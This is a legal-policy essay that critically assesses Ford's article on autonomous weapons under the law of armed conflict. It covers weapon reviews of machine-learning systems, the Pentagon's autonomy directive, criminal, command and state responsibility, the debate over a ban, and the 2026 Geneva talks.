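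Ford's comparison with the cruise missile obscures a difference in spatial control. The missile's program determines where it will strike, while the geographic boundary he suggests for an AEW determines only where it may strike and does not protect a farmer inside it. The three dimensions limit how much harm a mistake can do, but preventing the mistake depends on how well the weapon recognises targets, which only testing can establish.

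### Weapon reviews and machine learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Some weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, either because they cause superfluous injury or because nobody can aim them or control their effects. Ford does not think autonomy alone puts a weapon in either group. The harder part of the review is deciding whether the weapon is lawful in its normal and expected use.

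Ford expects many AEWs to rely on machine learning. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers might give an algorithm millions of images of tanks, and it adjusts itself as its identifications improve. He sees two problems, both of which can arise without the software malfunctioning. If the developers label trucks as tanks, the algorithm will be worse at recognising both. And if every tank in the images is in a forest, the algorithm may learn that a tank is a tank-like object surrounded by trees, and then miss tanks in the desert.

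Ford gives the example of a weapon that misses tanks in the desert, which makes it ineffective but not obviously unlawful. The same flaw could cause a much worse error that his example doesn't cover, in which the algorithm classifies a logging truck among trees as a tank. Reviewers therefore need to count false alarms separately from missed targets.

Ford is clearer about how surroundings affect a weapon's performance. Unlike a bullet, a weapon that depends on sensors may behave differently by day and by night. He imagines tests in which Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, distinguishes military from civilian objects 98% of the time in dry, sunny weather. The commander could use that figure in the same conditions, but could not infer from it how well Harpy would perform in rain, fog or darkness.

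Even in sunshine, the share of attacks that hit civilian objects would depend on where the weapon was used. Suppose the 98% accuracy figure applies equally to military and civilian radars, and an army sends enough Harpies to attack every radar they identify as hostile. In an area with 100 radars of each kind, they would attack 98 military radars and 2 civilian ones. In an area with 10 military and 1,000 civilian radars, they would attack about 10 military radars and 20 civilian ones, so about two thirds of the attacks would hit civilian objects. This strengthens Ford's recommendation that every review state the circumstances for which it approves the weapon.

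Ford also recommends that lawyers with technical expertise, or a team from several disciplines, carry out the review and specify which tasks belong to people and which to the machine. Ideally, they should review the weapon when it moves from research into development, again before the army fields it, and periodically afterwards, using reports on its performance. They should also ask whether all copies of the weapon have had the same training and whether it keeps learning in the field, since it may then gradually become different from the weapon they approved.

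Ford returned to the subject with James Farrant in *Autonomous Weapons and Weapon Reviews* (2017), an *International Law Studies* article that grew out of a British-hosted forum on weapon reviews. Meier had proposed in Geneva that states draft a non-binding document on good practice in reviewing weapons that use advanced technology. The group Article 36 suggested studying how reviews could assess meaningful human control, but it also wanted a binding treaty.

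### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version that Ford used. The 2023 version may also be out of date, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. It isn't clear whether the department met the deadline.

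The 2023 version keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and includes most of what Ford asks for. Operators need training and a readily understandable interface. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Testing must be realistic and account for an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.

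After a preliminary legal review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. After a further legal review, three must approve it again before it is fielded. The department must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. If its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings change substantially, it must go through the approvals again. This resembles Ford's third review, except that it is triggered by a change rather than a fixed schedule.

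The senior approvals don't apply to human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles and similar objects, which seems to exempt Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive them for urgent military need. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. It reported that later official statements were more ambiguous. So the procedure closest to Ford's proposal was used rarely, if at all, in the years around his article.

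Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing and weaken human judgment, causing friendly fire and civilian deaths. A Senate committee had already approved a draft bill that would write the 2023 review process into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also make the American phrase more specific by requiring human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill. Without such a law, a defense secretary can loosen most of these safeguards by changing department policy, although the duties in the law of armed conflict would remain.

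### Individual criminal responsibility

Ford tests direct liability with two cases. In the first, an operator fires a surface-to-air missile at a plainly civilian aircraft and it destroys the aircraft ten seconds later, so the operator has obviously caused the deaths. In the second, someone activates an AEW in January to hunt enemy aircraft, and it shoots down an airliner in April. If programmers had set it to destroy the first airliner it encountered, Ford thinks the person who activated it caused the deaths. If it selected the airliner from many possible targets, he would ask whether it could distinguish military from civilian aircraft, how accurate it was, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether the army had tested it in similar surroundings.

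These are good questions, but most concern fault rather than causation. If a landmine kills someone three months after a soldier lays it, laying it still caused the death. The delay in the airliner case makes it harder to show what the commander had in mind.

The crime of wilful killing requires awareness that the victim is protected. In April, the commander may not know the airliner exists until the weapon hits it. Ford argues that gross negligence, meaning conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards", can be enough, but ordinary carelessness is not. Test results then become evidence, so a commander who used the weapon in fog after its reviewers had approved it only for clear weather would be far easier to convict than one who kept within the approval.

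That commander would probably be harder to convict at the International Criminal Court. Ford notes that the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, appears to require a more culpable state of mind for crimes such as wilful killing. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. Ford also suggests that planners who together deploy a weapon they know cannot distinguish civilians might be liable as co-perpetrators. He relies on a 2007 decision in the court's *Lubanga* case, under which being aware of a risk and accepting it was enough. In 2014, however, the appeals judges in the same case required virtual certainty that the crime would follow in the ordinary course of events. Planners who only accepted a risk that their weapon would unlawfully harm civilians would therefore probably escape conviction at the court.

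Developers are even harder to hold liable for war crimes. War crimes require an armed conflict, and engineers often finish their work before one begins. Ford cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no war crimes case that held anyone liable for acts before the conflict started. Even an engineer who deliberately built a weapon to commit war crimes might escape liability under war crimes law. The gap may be narrower for modern software, since developers may keep updating a weapon during the conflict.

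### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for crimes committed by their subordinates if the superiors had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if he or she "should have known" of the crimes. If a weapon could count as a subordinate, the doctrine might therefore make careless commanders liable where the rules on direct liability do not.

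Ford suggests that an autonomous weapon might count as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. He points out that a dictionary definition of "subordinate" includes things, and that international tribunals have accepted that a commander can be responsible for a "thing" such as a military unit. But he adds that a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would break the relationship on which the doctrine depends. Two pages later, he writes that a machine "is not a subordinate within the meaning of the Conventions or Protocols", although armies can train some machines as they train soldiers and may have a parallel duty to do so.

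The later statement is better. The cases about units mean that prosecutors needn't name each soldier who committed a crime, but they still have to show that people in the unit committed it. A weapon cannot form the intent that most war crimes require, and nobody can punish it. Ford says that an AEW has no awareness of its victim's status. Without a crime by a subordinate, the commander had nothing to prevent or punish.

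Command responsibility still applies when the subordinates are human, for example when operators knowingly send a weapon into a town where it can't distinguish civilians, and their commander learns of this and does nothing. Ford's discussion of test results is useful in that situation, because a report that the weapon is unreliable helps to show what the commander should have known. The discussion doesn't help when the operators acted lawfully on the information they had and the weapon did something unexpected.

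Ford cites the International Criminal Court's 2016 conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two in June 2018, after Ford's article appeared. This does little to weaken the article, because Ford uses the trial judgment only to define command responsibility and to describe it as a distinct form of liability, and the acquittal was not based on either point. He relies on *Čelebići*, a case from the Yugoslavia tribunal, for his main test.

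The appeal in *Bemba* does affect Ford's suggestion that testing a weapon, monitoring it and correcting its faults could count among the reasonable measures that a commander must take. The majority held that the trial judges were wrong to find that Bemba had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures, partly because they had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. It added that commanders don't have to take every conceivable measure. A commander whose operators misuse a weapon far away could cite that reasoning, though it would do little to excuse ignoring a test report.

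### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Ford takes this rule from the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Article 5 attributes to a state the acts of a "person or entity" that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Ford suggests that activating an AEW might empower it in this sense, since fighting wars is a governmental function. Article 7 makes the state responsible even when such an entity exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so the state would be responsible for strikes that nobody anticipated.

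The suggestion treats the weapon as if it were an official. Article 5 mainly covers bodies outside the state's own structure, such as a private company that runs a prison. Article 4, which Ford also mentions, covers the state's organs and is enough here. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so when soldiers activate a weapon, their conduct is the state's conduct, regardless of whether the weapon is an entity or whether it disobeyed.

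But attribution alone doesn't establish a breach. Proportionality depends on the harm that attackers expected, and the duty to take precautions depends on what was feasible. Suppose an army thoroughly tested the weapon that hit the airliner, used it only as its reviewers had approved, and had no reason to expect the error. The deaths are attributable to the state, but the state may not have broken those rules, and there may be no individual to prosecute. If there was a breach, the state must stop the conduct and make full reparation, unless it can rely on an exception such as self-defence or force majeure. Ford accepts that limits on jurisdiction would make it hard to bring such a claim before the International Court of Justice or a domestic court.

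## The article's place in the legal debate and its later citation

Ford's article appeared five years into a public debate about banning autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in April 2013 to press for a ban, and representatives of more than eighty states met in Geneva to discuss the idea in May 2014. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) thought that few campaigns against a class of weapon had moved so fast.

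Ford writes that he considers "the entirety of positions". He sorts the objections into three groups: that the law demands inherently human judgments, that the technology isn't good enough, and that the existing rules don't fit. But he states all three in one sentence and names the objectors only in footnotes, so the strength of their arguments is easy to miss.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, replies to 16 arguments against a ban. Ford cites the group's 2012 report but not this one. *Making the Case* argues that distinction depends on understanding people. To tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, someone may have to interpret tone of voice, facial expressions or body movements. Human Rights Watch thinks humans can do this because they identify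 with other humans, and doubts that programmers can reproduce the ability.

Proportionality is another difficulty. Lawyers judge it by asking whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack, and Human Rights Watch regards reasonableness as partly a moral standard. It also argues that a commander's assessment when sending out the weapon cannot replace one made at the time of the strike, because proportionality depends on conditions at that moment.

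Ford answers much of this by arguing that armies can keep the weapons out of situations that require such judgments. Human Rights Watch had already replied to that argument by pointing out that almost any condemned weapon has some imaginable lawful use. Defenders of cluster munitions, it noted, used to describe firing them at a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies nevertheless used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

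Because this is a prediction about how armies behave, it counts against Ford's claim that the law *ensures* lawful use but doesn't refute his weaker claim that the law can separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. Cluster bombs are an inexact precedent, because programmers can build a boundary or a time limit into an autonomous weapon but not into an ordinary cluster bomb. But an army can also widen that boundary when the war is going badly.

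The two sides are also partly discussing different weapons. According to Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), Human Rights Watch had not proposed banning less autonomous systems, such as the human-supervised Aegis and Patriot defences. Ford puts Patriot's automatic mode at level III and uses weapons of that kind to show that existing law works. Some of the best evidence for his claim about "most types" therefore comes from weapons that the proposed ban would not have covered.

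Ford and Human Rights Watch disagree less about responsibility than their conclusions suggest. Both find some of the same gaps in criminal liability, but Human Rights Watch treats them as a reason for a ban, while Ford looks to testing and state responsibility to narrow them. Human Rights Watch also considers lawsuits against programmers and manufacturers, which Ford leaves out. It expects most of these lawsuits to fail, because the US government is presumptively immune and its contractors share that protection if they follow government specifications and don't mislead the military.

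Ford doesn't discuss the Martens Clause either. Under this provision of Additional Protocol I, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch argues that the clause applies because no treaty specifically addresses autonomous weapons, and that it favours a ban. Crootof thinks it doesn't apply. Ford may well agree with Crootof, but he should have explained why, since he claims to consider every position.

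*On banning autonomous weapon systems: Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making* (Asaro, 2012) argues that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgment. Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, derives from this a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". If Asaro is right, even a machine that never misidentified anyone would be unlawful if it began an attack by itself.

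Ford takes the opposite view and would let a reliable machine take the precautions itself. He reads the law as requiring a result, regardless of who or what produces it. Additional Protocol I doesn't settle the matter. Its reference to those who "plan or decide upon an attack" implies that a person makes some decision, but it doesn't specify how close to the strike that decision must be. Asaro therefore has to argue that the requirement is implicit, and Ford never explains why it isn't. Ford cites Asaro again only to support his point that people control all weapons through time, space and effects.

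### The case for existing law

Ford's position is closest to that of Schmitt and Thurnher, who replied to Human Rights Watch by accusing it of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, with lawful weapons used unlawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the Naval War College, where Ford later did his research, and Schmitt is the first person Ford thanks.

Schmitt and Thurnher illustrate this with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so launching them at cities was unlawful, but launching them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. By the same reasoning, a military could lawfully use an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians against tanks in a remote desert, or on the high seas far from shipping routes. They conclude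 that a general ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

Ford shares Schmitt and Thurnher's central idea, that legality usually depends on how people use a particular system, and cites them for it. He also borrows their desert example. His additions are mostly practical. Schmitt and Thurnher divide weapons into semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous, while Ford grades each function of a weapon separately. They expect future systems to learn by observing their surroundings, and Ford asks how reviewers would test such a weapon. He also gives commanders a single list of control mechanisms.

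But two of Ford's four mechanisms, updates and human involvement, could fail just when commanders need them in the wars that Schmitt and Thurnher expect. Schmitt and Thurnher give three reasons why armies will want to take people out of the loop. Remote control requires a large staff, by some estimates at least 55 people for a single Predator drone. An enemy can jam the communications link or attack it through a computer network. And combat may become too fast for human operators. Updates need a working link, and human involvement usually needs both a link and time, so commanders might be left with only restriction and sophistication.

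They also regard tampering as the only real risk of losing control of a weapon, since hackers might turn it against civilians or the army's own troops. Ford doesn't discuss this risk, although it affects what a weapon review should test.

Ford uses Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) as his example of the view that current legal norms are adequate, though their position is somewhat less settled. They proposed that codes of conduct evolve gradually from traditional legal and ethical principles. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they accepted that autonomous weapons might need some special regulation. They also opposed an early ban on moral grounds, arguing that it would stop research before anyone knew how far automation could reduce the harm of war.

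Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, described a debate between supporters of regulation under existing principles and supporters of a pre-emptive treaty ban. Crootof, then a doctoral student in law at Yale, fits neither side. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on conclusions from the information it gathers and constraints that people have programmed. On this definition, several armies already had autonomous weapons, including sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and at what target. Schmitt and Thurnher had written two years earlier that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

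Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could not be inherently unlawful as a class, because armies were already using some of them lawfully. Crootof also thought a complete ban would probably fail, because states rarely give up weapons that are both lawful and uniquely effective. After studying earlier attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to blinding lasers, Crootof identified eight qualities that make success more likely. Only one of them, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. But Crootof thought states needed to regulate these weapons deliberately and soon, by treaty or by less formal means.

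Crootof accepts much of Ford's reasoning and still wants new rules, which makes her position harder for him to answer than a call for a ban. Ford cites Crootof on definitions but doesn't address her call for new rules, though his own article contains support for it. Nobody has quantified reasonable certainty, and the United States and the ICRC disagree about when a civilian stops participating in hostilities. Existing law applies to both questions, but programmers still need answers, and states could agree on some of them.

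### Ford in Geneva

In April 2016, Ford and the law professor Chris Jenks attended the third informal meeting of experts under the CCW, which they described in *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016). They found that the talks still focused on the four issues Sarah Knuckey had identified after the first meeting in 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapon reviews. Ford's article discusses all four at length, and its structure follows them closely.

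The dispute over whether to define autonomy took up the most time. Some civil society groups opposed a definition because they thought seeking agreement on one would slow the talks. Ten states stressed the need for a clear accountability framework, but Just Security reported that in most cases states used the word "accountability" without explaining it.

On two points, this report is less favourable to Ford's case than his article. Ford and Jenks wrote that most states embraced the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it, while the article attributes the phrase only to "some States" and lists nine. They also reported that China questioned whether national weapon reviews were enough to ensure that weapons were lawful, and that India questioned whether reviews were useful at all. The article relies heavily on reviews but mentions neither doubt. China's is hard to dismiss, because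 a state that reviews its own weapon is judging its own conduct, often in secret.

The meeting recommended creating a formal group of governmental experts. Just Security reported that, in the final session, a Russian representative warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

### Later citations

There is little evidence that the article influenced later work. Sari cites it for the ordinary meaning of "select", but this is a minor citation because Ford had taken that meaning from a dictionary.

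Lawyers kept working on the same question. Hughes's doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), asks whether present international law is sufficient or states need new law. Hughes adds that an autonomous weapon acts as both a weapon and a fighter, so two sets of rules written for humans may be relevant. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, 2021) is closer to Crootof's question about what makes regulation succeed. It considers the timing of regulation and a weapon's effectiveness, novelty and deployment.

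### The question among states

Ford counted 14 states that had called for a pre-emptive ban by April 2016, including Pakistan, Mexico, Egypt and the Holy See. The latest count from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, appeared midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Such an instrument could ban some autonomous weapons and only regulate others, so some of the 98 states may not support a complete ban as Ford's 14 did. But if the campaign's count is right, 98 governments want more than the rules Ford considers sufficient.

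Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree at the conference on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), adds that the group of experts will continue drafting until 2028. The group will also recommend whether the resulting document should be legally binding.

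Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would add new rules only "where necessary". Løvold supports a treaty, and the account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways.

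That wording comes close to Ford's view of the law. If existing rules are sufficient, a protocol can do little more than explain them. The majority wanted more, but it made repeated concessions on Friday night. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Because they must act by consensus, Russia or any other party can still block binding rules, much as the Russian representative had threatened to do ten years earlier.

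Løvold also blames the United States, which the article accuses of joining Russia in weakening the text, both at the conference and at the experts' meeting in September. But the objections it reports from the final night are all Russian, so the American role is less clear than the headline suggests. American resistance to binding rules would not be unusual. *Autonomous Weapons: How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons*, a law journal article, reports that most major military powers oppose new international regulations and point to existing law instead. Their agreement with Ford is weak evidence that he is right, because these states have the most to lose from new restrictions.

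The ICRC called for new binding rules in its March 2026 working paper. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require human supervision. Many of these limits are what Ford calls restriction and human involvement. He would leave commanders to work out which limits existing law requires for a particular weapon and mission, while the ICRC wants states to agree on them in advance. Under the ICRC's proposal, the weapon Ford describes for killing people who plant roadside bombs would be illegal because it targets people, even if its sensors never made a mistake.
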